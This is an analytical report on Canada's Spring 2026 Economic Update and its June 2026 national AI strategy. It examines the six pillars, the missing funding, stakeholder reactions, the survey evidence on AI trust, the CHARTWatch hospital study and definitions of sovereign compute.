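Growth capital is investment for companies that already have a product and need money to expand. A government that unlocks it usually persuades others to supply some of the money, for example by sharing the risk with pension funds. The November 2025 budget contained two measures of this type, neither specific to AI. The pillar could be a new name for these or an addition to them. "Champions" also suggests that the government would choose companies to back, an approach on which members of its own task force had disagreed.

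The phrase "anchor customer" came from the task force reports, and the government added "strategic". For a young company, an anchor customer provides a contract large and long enough for the company to hire staff or borrow money against it. The government does not say how much it would buy, which departments would buy, or whether a supplier would have to be Canadian-owned or just have an office in Canada. Canada's trade agreements limit how far the government can favour domestic suppliers in larger contracts, with exceptions for areas such as national security. "Strategic" may refer to those exceptions, or it may just be emphasis.

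### Pillar 6: Building Trusted Partnerships and Global Alliances

The government plans to work with "a variety of trusted partners" to align standards, invest in innovation jointly with other countries and help Canadian companies reach foreign markets. It wants the resulting "AI ecosystem" to be based on democratic values.

The government does not name the partners or explain how it decides which countries to trust. Its timeline for the preceding six months includes an agreement with Australia on AI, critical minerals and defence. It also includes new partnerships with China and Qatar, and $70 billion in investment from the United Arab Emirates. Those deals were about trade and investment generally, but AI data centres need a lot of capital, and Canada might have to choose between the richest investors and those from the most democratic countries.

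"Align standards" raises a similar difficulty. The European Union had a detailed AI law, while the United States had shown little interest in one. Canada could align its standards with European rules, American practice, or technical standards from international bodies, and each choice would suit different exporters. Talks on the trade agreement with the United States and Mexico were two months away, so the government may have had reasons not to be specific.

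### Where the money would have been

The government usually introduces new measures in the update with a bullet point containing the words "the Spring Economic Update 2026 proposes" or "announces". The tax exemption right after the AI passage has one, and so does a plan to promote competition that had no funding or details yet. The AI passage has none, which suggests that the finance department considered the pillars notice of a later document, not a measure. AI is also missing from the other places where a funded measure might appear.

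| Part of the update | What the government lists there | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship measures in the introduction | Canada Strong Fund, Team Canada Strong, affordability, safer communities | None |
| Separate backgrounder of key measures | 25 items | Mentioned once, as a technology for building cars |
| Chart of sector strategies, 2025–31 | Defence industry ($7.7 billion), cars ($6.9 billion), trade ($5.7 billion), critical minerals ($5 billion), nature ($3.7 billion); about $26 billion after overlaps | None |
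| Cost tables for the two chapters | $37.5 billion in net new measures over six years | No line |
| Annex table of decisions since the November 2025 budget | Program renewals and a few new items, by department | No line |
| Annex table of capital investments | Infrastructure, tax credits, research, housing | No line for AI or compute |
| Annex of planned legislation | 11 changes to the law, from employment insurance to searches of mail | No privacy or online safety bill |

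These gaps mean different things. The chart includes existing spending, so officials could have entered AI with the money from earlier budgets. AI's absence therefore shows that it did not yet have a strategy to chart. The legislative annex covers only measures proposed in the update, so the privacy bill's absence is not evidence that ministers had dropped it. The backgrounder lists what the Government of Canada wanted people to notice, and it leaves out AI policy. Consultants at NATIONAL, by contrast, put the six pillars among the key measures.

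The cost tables are better evidence, but they omit the update's biggest commitment, $25 billion for the Canada Strong Fund. They include only $6 million for an office to set the fund up. Accountants do not treat buying shares as an expense, because the government exchanges cash for an asset, so the $25 billion is not part of the update's $37.5 billion in new spending. According to the professional accountants' body CPA Ontario, 45% of that new spending goes to affordability measures such as the groceries benefit and the fuel tax holiday, and the update's own tables support that figure. An AI investment made by buying shares could also be missing from the tables, but the update's text does not promise an AI investment.

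The government announced no AI funding in the April update, but it may have set some aside. The last line of the annex table of recent decisions covers measures that the government has not announced, with a net cost of about $5.5 billion over six years, most of it in 2027–28 and later. According to a note, the line includes provisions for cabinet decisions "not yet made", along with national security, contract negotiations and lawsuits. Nobody outside the government could tell whether any of the money was for the AI strategy.

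Two items show how differently the update treated plans that were ready. The Canada Strong Fund is Canada's first national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The government would put in $25 billion over three years. A new Crown corporation with an independent board would run the fund and buy minority stakes in Canadian projects and companies, alongside private investors on the same terms. Individual Canadians could also invest their savings and share in the gains, with their original investment protected. Many details were still to come, but the fund had funding, a structure and an office to get it started.

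The fund could also become a source of growth capital for AI companies. The government does not rule that out, but the sectors it names are infrastructure, advanced manufacturing, energy, mining and telecommunications. It expects the first investments to go to projects already before its Major Projects Office and to firms with other federal support. The office's 15 projects at the time were mines, power lines, ports, roads and gas plants, and none was an AI data centre. Senator Colin Deacon and Liam Gill of MaRS, a Toronto innovation hub, told BetaKit they hoped the fund would invest in growing companies.

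The Defence Investment Agency, which manages large military purchases, is a much smaller case. The government proposed $103.8 million over five years to make it a stand-alone body, plus $22.3 million a year after that. In the cost table, the five-year figure is $30 million a year, or $150 million, less $47 million that the finance department had already set aside or would take from existing budgets. The law that would create the agency is on the list of planned legislation. Any of the six AI pillars could have had a similar entry if the cabinet had decided what it wanted to do.

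A shortage of money does not explain the difference very well. The economy had done better than the finance department expected in November, which improved the forecast for 2026–27 by $15.7 billion. New measures since the budget, chiefly for groceries, fuel, students and Indigenous services, used up the same amount, so the deficit stayed at about $65 billion.

The official explanation, which Ouslis gave to Global News, was that the government "isn't detailing each aspect of the AI strategy as it will be released shortly". The strategy came out five weeks later. This timing explains why the pillars were described so briefly, but it doesn't fully explain the missing funding, because the update was the last fiscal document before the fall budget.

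### The procurement program and the new majority

Two other developments that month made parts of the list easier to carry out. First, the government promised to launch a Small and Medium Business Procurement Program "later this spring". The program would modernize digital tools and remove barriers so that smaller Canadian firms could compete for federal contracts. The government described it in a different part of the chapter, as an extension of its Buy Canadian policy, and it was not specific to AI.

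Under that policy, in force since December 2025, federal buyers give priority to Canadian suppliers and materials. The federal government buys about $37 billion in goods and services a year. By mid-April 2026 the policy had applied to tenders worth around $3.6 billion, and departments had awarded $527.9 million in contracts. The government's examples included vaccines, building management, breathing apparatus maintenance and military communication systems, but no AI.

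The update included no separate budget for the new program. The annex contains $26 million for 2026–27 and $18 million for 2027–28 to extend support for "improving procurement opportunities for Canadian businesses", but the government does not state whether this money would fund the program. Grace Lee Reynolds, the chief executive of MaRS, told BetaKit that if the program worked as intended, it could give early-stage companies access that they had long found very hard to get. The program would provide only half of what Pillar 5 needs, because it would help small AI companies bid for contracts without committing the government to buy from them as an anchor customer.

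The second development was the new Liberal majority, which gave the government the votes to pass the laws in Pillar 1. The government tabled the update one year to the day after the election that had left it with a minority. BetaKit reported that the Liberals were also restructuring the House of Commons committees, which still reflected the minority, to gain control of them.

The committees matter because Bill C-27 spent more than twenty months in one before it lapsed. Even the November 2025 budget did not become law until March 2026. With a majority in the House and on its committees, the government could set the pace for a privacy or online harms bill and reject amendments it disliked. A minister would still have to introduce the bill, and the Senate would have to pass it. On 28 April, neither bill was before Parliament, and the government could no longer blame the opposition for that.

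### Reactions

Two people who welcomed the pillars interpreted them in nearly opposite ways. Sonja Solomun, of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, saw a "discernible shift" in the government's decision to make safety and trust the first pillar. She told Global News that AI would earn public trust only if safety came first, "not as an afterthought to economic growth". Lee Reynolds took the pillars as a sign that the government considered AI an economic opportunity to lead, "not just a technology to regulate".

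The text supports both of them to some extent. Safety comes first, whereas Solomon's June 2025 speech put scaling up the industry and adoption ahead of trust. But only one of the six pillars is about protection, and most of the others are about adoption, compute, companies and foreign markets. Listing safety first doesn't commit the government to anything, and Solomun herself called implementation "everything".

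She also noted that the pillars contain nothing on rules for AI chatbots or on how the government would hold AI companies accountable. The government had partly addressed chatbots, since Miller had promised that his online harms bill would cover them, but it had not addressed accountability. Independent audits and penalties had been among the main requests in the consultation, and the government could have mentioned either without revealing the details of a bill.

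Solomun's third objection was that Canada planned to expand energy-intensive data centres without a "real framework" for their environmental impact, which she called "a major misstep". The update addresses this only with the word "sustainable" in Pillar 4, which is little given how often respondents to the consultation had raised environmental harms. Solomun also wanted young people at the centre of the strategy, because AI would affect them more than any other group. The consultation had hardly reached those under 18.

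Technology companies complained instead that the update offered them little. It "does little to show that the government is taking the digital economy seriously", said Patrick Searle, chief executive of the Council of Canadian Innovators, in a statement that BetaKit quoted. Searle argued that innovative firms drive the productivity growth Canada needs to make life more affordable and attract investment, and that it was a bad time to leave them out, with trade talks coming up. He acknowledged that the government had pointed to future strategies that might remove barriers for growing companies, but said the update itself "came up short".

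Others in the industry were more patient. TECHNATION, an association of technology companies, stressed that governments had less money to spend and faced difficult trade-offs. Its *Response to the Federal Spring Economic Update* (2026) credited the government with trying to balance careful budgeting against targeted investment. Josh Tabish of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, told BetaKit that it would be "easy to dunk on the government for taking this long", but he was glad to see thoughtful policy taking shape on a technology that could affect Canada's competitiveness for a generation. Lee Reynolds singled out Pillar 5 and said that growth capital and a government customer were exactly what the companies at MaRS needed to stay in Canada.

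Searle and Lee Reynolds disagree partly because she was responding to the direction of the pillars and he to the contents of a fiscal document. As a fiscal document, the update did offer AI companies very little. They could benefit from the procurement program and from some simplification in how research tax credits are administered, both open to firms in any field.

Vass Bednar, managing director of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, told BetaKit that Canada's sovereignty is weakest in the digital economy because foreign "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, dominate it and "we assert very little Canadian governance". She accepted that trade and defence were worthy priorities but wanted more concrete progress on digital sovereignty.

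Pillar 4 promises Canadian governance in almost the same words, but only for compute that does not exist yet. Bednar's complaint was that Canadian businesses and public bodies already keep their data and run their software on foreign platforms. New data centres would not change that unless customers moved to them. The federal government could move some of its own work, which might be the most useful thing an anchor customer could do, but the pillars do not connect the anchor customer role to reliance on foreign platforms.

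Gowling WLG's *2026 spring economic update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main objections of three opposition leaders, none of which concerned AI. Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre called the update a "credit card budget" that would bring higher taxes and more debt. Yves-François Blanchet of the Bloc Québécois said it did too little for steel and aluminum producers hit by tariffs. Avi Lewis of the New Democrats found the affordability measures too weak and, like Poilievre, objected to paying for a sovereign wealth fund with borrowed money.

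## The June 2026 strategy on protection, skills and adoption

Mark Carney launched the full strategy on 4 June 2026 at Toronto General Hospital, five weeks after the spring update. It covers the next five years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). Each pillar has a chapter with an argument, success stories and lists of "key actions". The chapters on protection, skills and adoption contain 34 of these actions, which range from programs worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a promise to promote an accessibility standard that Canada had already published.

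### The April wording, regrouped

ISED reused the April summaries of the pillars almost word for word. Five of the six differ only in punctuation. In Pillar 3, ISED shortened "small- and medium-sized enterprises" to "SMEs" and trimmed the circular phrase about public services. The government had evidently settled how to describe the pillars by 28 April, and the June document adds the actions under them.

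The government also published two looser versions. In a news release on 5 June, it wrote that it "will modernize" privacy and online safety laws, whereas in April it had written only that trust "requires" modern ones. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page for general readers, replaces the strategy's "align standards" with "develop and share standards" when describing Canada's work with its partners. Aligning could mean adopting rules that others wrote, but the change is probably plain-language editing.

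The strategy's new element is its grouping of the pillars under three principles: trust (protection and foreign partnerships), opportunity (skills and adoption) and sovereignty (compute and Canadian companies). ISED argues that adoption links the three, because people will not use AI they do not trust, and if they use it without Canadian skills, companies and infrastructure, much of the benefit will go abroad. Solomon had put adoption near the top of his priorities a year earlier, and the strategy now treats safety largely as a way to increase it.

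The grouping is fairly loose. The strategy puts partnerships under trust, but Carney discussed them under sovereignty in his launch speech (transcript in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*). He described them as the second step of a rule to build in Canada first, then work with allies, and buy from abroad last. The principles also don't determine who is responsible for what. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* that nobody could tell whether the prime minister, Solomon or a group of ministers had to make sure the government met its goals.

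### Where the trust and literacy figures come from

ISED argues that Canadians have begun to use AI, but not deeply or confidently, and that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints". Its main evidence is a ranking of 47 countries in which Canada came 44th for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI systems. Only 24% of Canadians reported any training in AI. ISED adds that 34% think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity.

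The ranking comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people, including 1,025 in Canada. The survey ran online between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Strategy's *AI skepticism is strong in Canada, survey shows*. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, paid for part of the study. According to the full report, the university team did the research independently.

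The study measured AI literacy by asking people whether they had had training, how much they knew about AI and how well they could use it. In Canada, 38% claimed moderate or high knowledge, against 52% globally, and 47% believed they could use AI tools effectively, according to KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025). Because people rated themselves, a country whose people were modest about their skills would rank below an equally skilled country whose people overstated them.

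Emerging economies generally did better than rich ones, which also lowers Canada's overall rank. Canada was 28th for literacy and 25th for trust among the 30 advanced economies, so 16 of the 17 emerging economies ranked above it for literacy and all 17 for trust. Canada still did badly against its peers, especially on literacy. The gap in training, 24% in Canada against 39% globally in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada ranks among least AI literate countries in the world* (2025), is also too wide for sample size to explain. But the survey was about 17 months old when Carney launched the strategy, which is a long time for a technology that people were adopting so quickly.

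The ranking doesn't establish that a lack of literacy and trust is holding back adoption. Many businesses may simply not see a use for AI. ISED cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms that don't use AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. A machine shop owner can trust AI and understand it reasonably well, yet have no use for it. ISED calls this "a translation problem" and proposes practical applications for each industry. If ISED is right, general AI courses will do more for the public's confidence than for business adoption.

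### Pillar 1: laws, programs and intentions

The protection chapter has ten key actions, and only one includes a sum of money. The biggest promises are two laws.

The first would modernize consumer privacy law. It would "enshrine a fundamental right to privacy", protect children's information from exploitation and give people more control over their data. Calling privacy a fundamental right could give a judge in a dispute a reason to weigh it more heavily than a company's commercial interests. The government also wants the law to cover surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge different customers different prices. A travel site might charge more to someone whose searches suggest an urgent trip. The law firm Blakes notes that Manitoba had already proposed a provincial ban on the practice.

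The second law, on online safety, would protect users of both social media and chatbots, according to Carney's office. This goes further than the lapsed Bill C-63. ISED promises to make interactions with chatbots "safe" but does not define the word. It could mean checking users' ages, stopping chatbots from encouraging self-harm, or requiring companies to tell the police about dangerous users. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had raised this last issue about OpenAI.

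A deepfake victim might need a different law for each problem. The Protecting Victims Act, a criminal justice bill that the government introduced in December 2025, would help to punish the person who sent the image. It would prohibit distributing sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person depicted and raise the penalties for sharing intimate images. Privacy law could give the victim a complaint against a company that misused their photographs, and an online safety law could make a platform remove the deepfake. The government mentions deepfakes in connection with both the privacy and online safety laws it has promised, but does not explain which problems each would cover.

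Blakes expected the government to build on its earlier privacy and online harms bills rather than propose a comprehensive AI law. Nothing in the chapter would replace AIDA, the AI bill that lapsed in 2025. ISED promises to protect vulnerable groups from "algorithmic biases", but none of the key actions requires anyone to test for them. Blakes thought the privacy bill would probably cover automated processing of personal information, which might provide some of the protection AIDA would have given to, for example, someone whose loan application is rejected by a lender's software.

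| Promise | Type | What the government had or specified on 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on distributing sexual deepfakes without consent | Law | Bill introduced in December 2025 |
| Consumer privacy reform | Law | No bill, no date |
| Online safety rules for social media and chatbots | Law | No bill, no date |
| Expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Program | $50 million |
| Canada Trusted AI Certification | Program | No budget, criteria or start date |
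| AI work at the Standards Council of Canada | Program | Renewed funding, but no sum |
| Watermarking and other transparency measures | Intention | A promise to "work on" them |
| Protection of elections from AI misinformation and foreign interference | Intention | No method |
| Work with leading AI companies on cyber and national security threats | Intention | No method |
| AI research with police and intelligence agencies on fraud and cyber defence | Intention | No budget |
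| Reform of the Privacy Act, which governs federal departments' use of personal data | Intention | A review that had already begun |

The strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute the same amount it received when it was created in 2024. The institute is to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The April update left open whether the institute would also get new powers. The strategy provides only money, so the institute still cannot require a company to let it examine a model.

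A watermark is a visible or hidden signal that the maker of an AI system adds to its output so that people or software can recognize it later. Watermarking works only if the makers cooperate, and most of the largest are American. Blakes could not tell whether the government had prepared legislation for either watermarking or the certification program. When reporters asked Carney whether watermarking would upset the United States, he said it would not and called watermarking "fundamental". His answer suggests that he cares about it but leaves open whether it would be compulsory.

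The certification program would help people identify trustworthy AI products. Members of the task force had proposed such trust labels. A label's value depends on who tests the products and how strict the criteria are, and ISED specifies neither. ISED wants the Standards Council's work to support AI testing and certification, so the council could supply the criteria. A certificate could also describe a version that customers no longer use, because companies update AI models often.

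Several news organizations made the lack of detail their main point on the day of the launch. Ha (2026) wrote in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the plan "lacks details on how Canadians will be protected". The Canadian Press called it "light on timelines and details" in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, called the strategy "very ambitious" but "very short on details", and said Canadians expected real answers on safety and privacy. New Democrat leader Avi Lewis wanted a regulatory framework before the government went further, and compared AI with forestry and banking, which Canada already regulates.

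Sara Austin, the founder of the charity Children First Canada, told Global News that the government had "put the cart before the horse" by promoting adoption before it had safeguards in place. Parliament would need months to pass the online safety law, and the government would then have to set up an independent regulator. She worried that the government was asking parents and children "to take a leap of faith" in the meantime.

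Global News reported no government reply to Austin. The government's general answer is in the strategy, where ISED writes that trust is "not a brake on innovation" but the foundation for adoption. Solomon's department added the next day that the strategy made security and safety "paramount". Neither statement addresses Austin's point about the order of events. The government could begin lending to businesses and training students under existing programs, while the protections depended on bills it had not yet introduced. It had some excuse for leaving out the bills' contents, because Canadian governments normally keep a bill confidential until a minister introduces it in Parliament, but it could still have given a date for the bills.

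### Pillar 2: courses, placements and culture

The June strategy turns April's broad promise of AI training for all Canadians into something close to a short course. A National AI Literacy Initiative will offer everyone free entry-level training, partly through public libraries and community organizations, with a focus on rural and northern areas. ISED wants the material to reach one million students starting post-secondary education. It also plans to train more than 3,000 schoolteachers, about twice as many as before, and give them learning kits for their classrooms.

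Amii, the national AI institute in Edmonton, has already reached more than 1,000 teachers in over 400 schools, and ISED says Amii trains 125,000 students a year. Amii has also begun writing an AI curriculum for early childhood educators with RRC Polytech, a Winnipeg college. ISED wants to extend Amii's approach through all three national institutes. Another $30 million goes to CanCode, which pays non-profit organizations to teach digital skills to children and their teachers. The federal government needs the provinces' cooperation to get any of this into regular lessons. ISED writes that it is working with them but mentions no agreement.

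The most unusual promise is to give every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents". An agent is an AI system that can carry out a task in several steps, such as searching for sources and drafting a summary, instead of only answering questions. Carney said this would include students at art schools and people training to be electricians or carpenters. The strategy has no budget, supplier or start date for the agents, and does not explain "trusted". The word may refer to the planned certification or to products from Canadian companies, in which case the government would become a very large customer for one of them. ISED does not connect the promise to either, or discuss how colleges and universities should deal with students who have an agent do their coursework.

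For young people who are looking for work, the government promises up to 90,000 "AI-related job opportunities".

| Program | Places |
|---|---|
| Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs | 45,000 |
| Skills for Success and other initiatives | 35,000 |
| Mitacs ADOPT and AI+X | 10,000 |

Carney said "over 90,000" in his speech, but the figure in the strategy is "up to" 90,000, which makes it a ceiling. Half of the places would come from two existing programs that subsidize wages for students and young workers. Mitacs is a non-profit organization that places student researchers with companies. Skills for Success has mostly funded training in basic skills such as reading and numeracy, so some of the 35,000 places may be courses rather than jobs. ISED does not define "AI-related", so a summer job in which a student uses a chatbot to write a museum's newsletter might count. It would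 also be hard to tell how many of the placements would have existed anyway.

The plans for people already in work are less definite. The government will "assess" training for mid-career workers, including in the skilled trades, with the aim of expanding employer-run courses. It has $50 million from the 2025 budget to add AI-powered matching to the Job Bank, its job-search website. It also intends to use its Women's Program to speed up AI adoption in mostly female occupations that AI could disrupt early, and to confront AI-related online abuse of women.

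In the strategy, ISED defines "pro-worker" AI as technology that adds to people's expertise instead of displacing them. It also wants workers to have a say in how their employers use AI, but none of the key actions gives them that right. In support of its approach, ISED cites an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, in which 80% said AI had improved their performance. The survey is weak evidence on displacement because it covered only people in work, which leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and is still unemployed.

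The strategy does not estimate how many people might lose their jobs, although Solomon acknowledges in his foreword that AI raises "hard questions about job security". Officials at a briefing on launch day did not answer repeated questions about possible job losses, according to Global News. An ISED spokesperson later said there was "currently little evidence of job losses in Canada due to AI adoption" and that the net effect on employment was highly uncertain. The reply is reasonable up to a point, but the government projected 250,000 new jobs under the same uncertainty. Lewis accused the government of showing "no concern" for the effect on workers, particularly young ones. The strategy mainly offers laid-off workers training, and it includes Statistics Canada's program to measure how AI affects jobs.

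The rest of the chapter covers culture and languages. A $50 million Creative Technology Program will help Canadian creators use AI "on their own terms". The program does not provide the opt-in consent and payment that artists asked for in the consultation, and none of the key actions deals with copyright. An illustrator could perhaps get a grant to experiment with an image generator, but she would have no new claim against the company that trained it on her drawings.

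The government will support Indigenous-led projects, building on language programs at Canadian Heritage and the National Research Council and on First Languages AI Reality, a project at the Montreal institute Mila. ISED mentions shared standards for using Indigenous data in training, language models for individual communities, and tools for land management and cultural heritage. It also supports self-determination over how people build and use AI in Indigenous contexts. Self-determination would address the consultation's complaint about unauthorized use of Indigenous works if it let communities refuse such use, but the strategy includes no mechanism for refusal. It also includes no new money for the projects.

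The commitment on French is easier to check. The government promises that federal AI systems will "perform equally well in both official languages". Officials could test this by giving a system the same tasks in English and French and comparing the error rates. The government also promises to work on tools that promote French in Quebec and in francophone communities elsewhere, but it doesn't name any.

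### Pillar 3: loans, missions and the public service

The government relies mainly on two $500 million programs to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. LIFT, from the Business Development Bank of Canada, helps them finance AI tools. The other $500 million will expand the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, through which the regional development agencies support companies that adopt or sell AI. The 2024 package included $200 million for those agencies.

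The programs suit different firms. A loan is useful to a manufacturer that has found a system to inspect its parts and can expect to save enough to repay the bank. It does little for the 78% of non-users who see no use for AI. For them, ISED plans an online tool that will assess whether a business is ready for AI, suggest uses and direct the owner to federal programs. Solomon had earlier raised the idea of tax credits, but the strategy offers only existing tax measures, namely the research tax credit and the "productivity super-deduction" from the 2025 budget, which lets companies write off certain investments faster.

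The chapter does not require firms to spend their loans on Canadian software, so Benjamin Bergen's concern about Canadian ownership still applies. The government promises to favour Canadian products only in its own purchasing.

The Office of Digital Transformation will speed up the public service's purchase and use of AI. A new Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows Program will recruit technical staff who can choose, evaluate and install AI systems. They could replace some of the outside advice that departments will lose under the consulting cut the government announced in April. ISED also promises to keep a "human-in-the-loop" for meaningful decisions, which usually means that an official reviews or approves what the software recommends. The strategy doesn't specify which decisions count as meaningful, how much time the official would have to disagree, or which services would change first.

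Under the AI Missions Program, the most distinctive part of the chapter, the government chooses a public problem, sets a measurable target, and brings researchers, companies and public bodies together to meet it. ISED thinks Canada has the parts of a strong AI industry but nothing that connects them around important problems. The first mission has $200 million to improve health outcomes. Carney suggested shorter emergency room waits, better access to family doctors, less paperwork for physicians and improved surgical methods, and said the health care sector would propose the projects. Missions in energy, agriculture and transportation are to follow.

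The health mission had no target at the launch, so it was incomplete by ISED's own definition. Improving health outcomes is too general a goal to measure, and it could mean shorter waits or better surgery, which need different projects. The federal government also does not run hospitals, which are a provincial responsibility. In *National AI Strategy* (2026), the consulting firm Santis Health welcomed the direction but found very few details on the rules or the funding. It warned that Canada would fall further behind if money and data systems arrived too slowly.

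The chapter also contains a plan for "workforce alliances", in which employers, unions and colleges identify the skills that a sector lacks. ISED promises alliances for six priority sectors but lists only five in the strategy.

### CHARTWatch as the model of useful adoption

ISED's clearest example of what it wants from AI is CHARTWatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The software continuously monitors data such as blood pressure and heart rate to identify patients at high risk of dying unexpectedly or needing intensive care. It then alerts doctors and nurses so they can start treatment earlier. ISED reports that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned the system on.

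The figure comes from a "nonrandomized, controlled study" by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. They studied 13,649 admissions to general internal medicine, the ward that used CHARTWatch, and 8,470 admissions to more specialized medical units that did not. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes the two comparisons the researchers made.

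The researchers compared patients on the general medicine ward before and after the hospital introduced CHARTWatch. Deaths could have fallen for other reasons, so the researchers also used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the other units from the change on the ward over the same time. If better staffing or a new drug had reduced deaths throughout the hospital, the subtraction would remove that part of the effect. The method cannot remove the effect of something else that changed only on the ward.

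This design is better than a simple before-and-after count but weaker than a trial that assigns wards to the system at random. The hospital's implementation period ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, according to *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, an article on another evaluation of the system. This timing adds to the uncertainty because it fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the kinds of patients on a medical ward and the pressure on its staff were changing quickly.

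Amol Verma led the development and implementation of CHARTWatch and was also the evaluation's lead author. He described such systems as "promising for reducing unexpected deaths", in a statement quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (2024). ISED goes further, writing that CHARTWatch demonstrates what AI investment can deliver "at scale", though the result comes from one service in one hospital. The 26% is a relative reduction, and ISED does not give the original death rate, so readers cannot tell how many lives the system may have saved.

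A similar tool has stronger evidence behind it. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a randomized trial in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, of a system that analyzes nurses' notes as they write them. In the units that used it, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. CHARTWatch, however, relies largely on vital signs and laboratory results, and such systems have had mixed success. The trial makes it more plausible that early warnings can save lives, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure.

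The hospital introduced the software together with a set procedure for staff to follow after high-risk alerts. Nurses also used the risk information to decide whom to watch more closely and how to divide patients among themselves. Verma and colleagues evaluated the software and these changes together, so their result does not separate the algorithm's effect from that of the extra attention. Unity Health, the network that runs St. Michael's, built the system itself, with its data scientists working alongside its doctors. Few small businesses have a team like that, and a loan to buy AI tools would not give them one.

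## The June 2026 strategy on compute, companies and alliances

The chapters on protection, skills and adoption are about getting Canadians to trust and use AI. The other three, on compute, companies and foreign partnerships, are about where that AI comes from. ISED admits that foreign companies own and control most of the AI data centres and cloud services available in Canada, and it wants to grow a "sovereign alternative". The definition of "sovereign" affects how much Canada has to build and whom the government can pay to build it.

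### Four tests of a sovereign data centre

ISED comes closest to a definition in one sentence of the compute chapter, which requires infrastructure to operate "under Canadian control and Canadian law" and not to depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. Unlike the government's 2024 definition, it does not require Canadian ownership.

Four facts about a data centre matter here: where it stands, who owns it, whose law reaches it, and who made its chips.

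If an American cloud company owns and runs a data centre in Quebec, both Canadian law and the CLOUD Act apply to it. The CLOUD Act is a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The US government could also order the company to stop serving a customer, which is the danger ISED describes. This data centre fails because an American company runs it. If the company only owned the building and rented it to a Canadian firm with its own machines, the data centre would probably pass. Blakes found nothing in the strategy to suggest that Canada would restrict foreign ownership of data centres.

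Any large AI data centre in Canada would use imported chips, even if a Canadian company owned and ran it. In 2025 the federal government finalized up to $240 million for a $725 million computing project by Cohere, a Toronto AI company (Government of Canada, 2025). Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the data centre would use the latest processors from the American company Nvidia, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. The US government would find it hard to withdraw chips already running in Canada, but it could block the sale of replacements, as it has done to China.

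The second data centre passes if "platforms" means cloud services, but if the word means everything a service relies on, no data centre in the country passes. ISED presumably intends the narrower meaning, because it acknowledges that almost all graphics processors, the main AI chips, are made abroad.

| Data centre | In Canada | Canadian-owned | Out of reach of US data demands | Canadian chips | Sovereign in the June sense |
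|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company owns and runs it in Quebec | Yes | No | No | No | Probably not |
| American company owns the building, Canadian firm owns and runs the machines | Yes | In part | Mostly | No | Probably |
| Canadian company owns and runs it with imported chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, unless "platforms" includes chips |

Roughly 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to a Centre for International Governance Innovation estimate that McLauchlan cites in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026). A scan sent from a Halifax hospital to a Montreal data centre might cross the border twice. ISED promises more fibre lines and satellite links, and in October 2026 Canada and the European Union said they would take the first steps toward a new transatlantic data cable.

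### Build, partner or buy

ISED calls its method "build-partner-buy". Canada will build its key capabilities at home whenever possible, and partner with trusted allies or buy what is already on the market "when appropriate". One project can involve all three. For example, a Canadian firm might build a data centre, buy Nvidia processors for it, and run its largest jobs on a European partner's machine.

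The order of preference is clear, but ISED sets no limit on the extra cost or delay a department should accept before moving down the list. For example, a department might have to choose between a foreign cloud service available next month and a Canadian one available in two years at a higher price.

The clearest example of partnering came after the strategy, when Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which pools European countries' supercomputers. Canada became its 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The network has 14 supercomputers, and Canadian researchers and businesses can apply to use JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany. Solomon described this as "access to a compute power no one can build alone". This access gives Canadians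 another option besides American cloud companies, but JUPITER is not sovereign compute in ISED's sense because Canada does not control the machine or govern the place where it is located.

### How much compute, and by when

ISED gives four compute figures that measure different things. The largest, 5.5 gigawatts (GW), comes from an analysis that ISED does not identify, and ISED acknowledges that estimates vary.

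| Figure | What it measures | Share of 5.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 GW | Estimated commercial need for AI compute in Canada by 2030 | 100% |
| 850 MW | Sovereign capacity that private partnerships have proposed by 2030 | 15% |
| 2.3 GW | Size to which those projects could grow, with no date | 42% |
| 100 MW | Minimum size that each large data centre must be able to reach | 2% |

Even if every proposal succeeds, sovereign data centres would meet less than a sixth of the estimated need in 2030. ISED expects hyperscalers to supply much of the rest and says Canada will keep welcoming their investment where it brings clear benefits. The government aims to have an alternative to foreign cloud companies, not to replace them.

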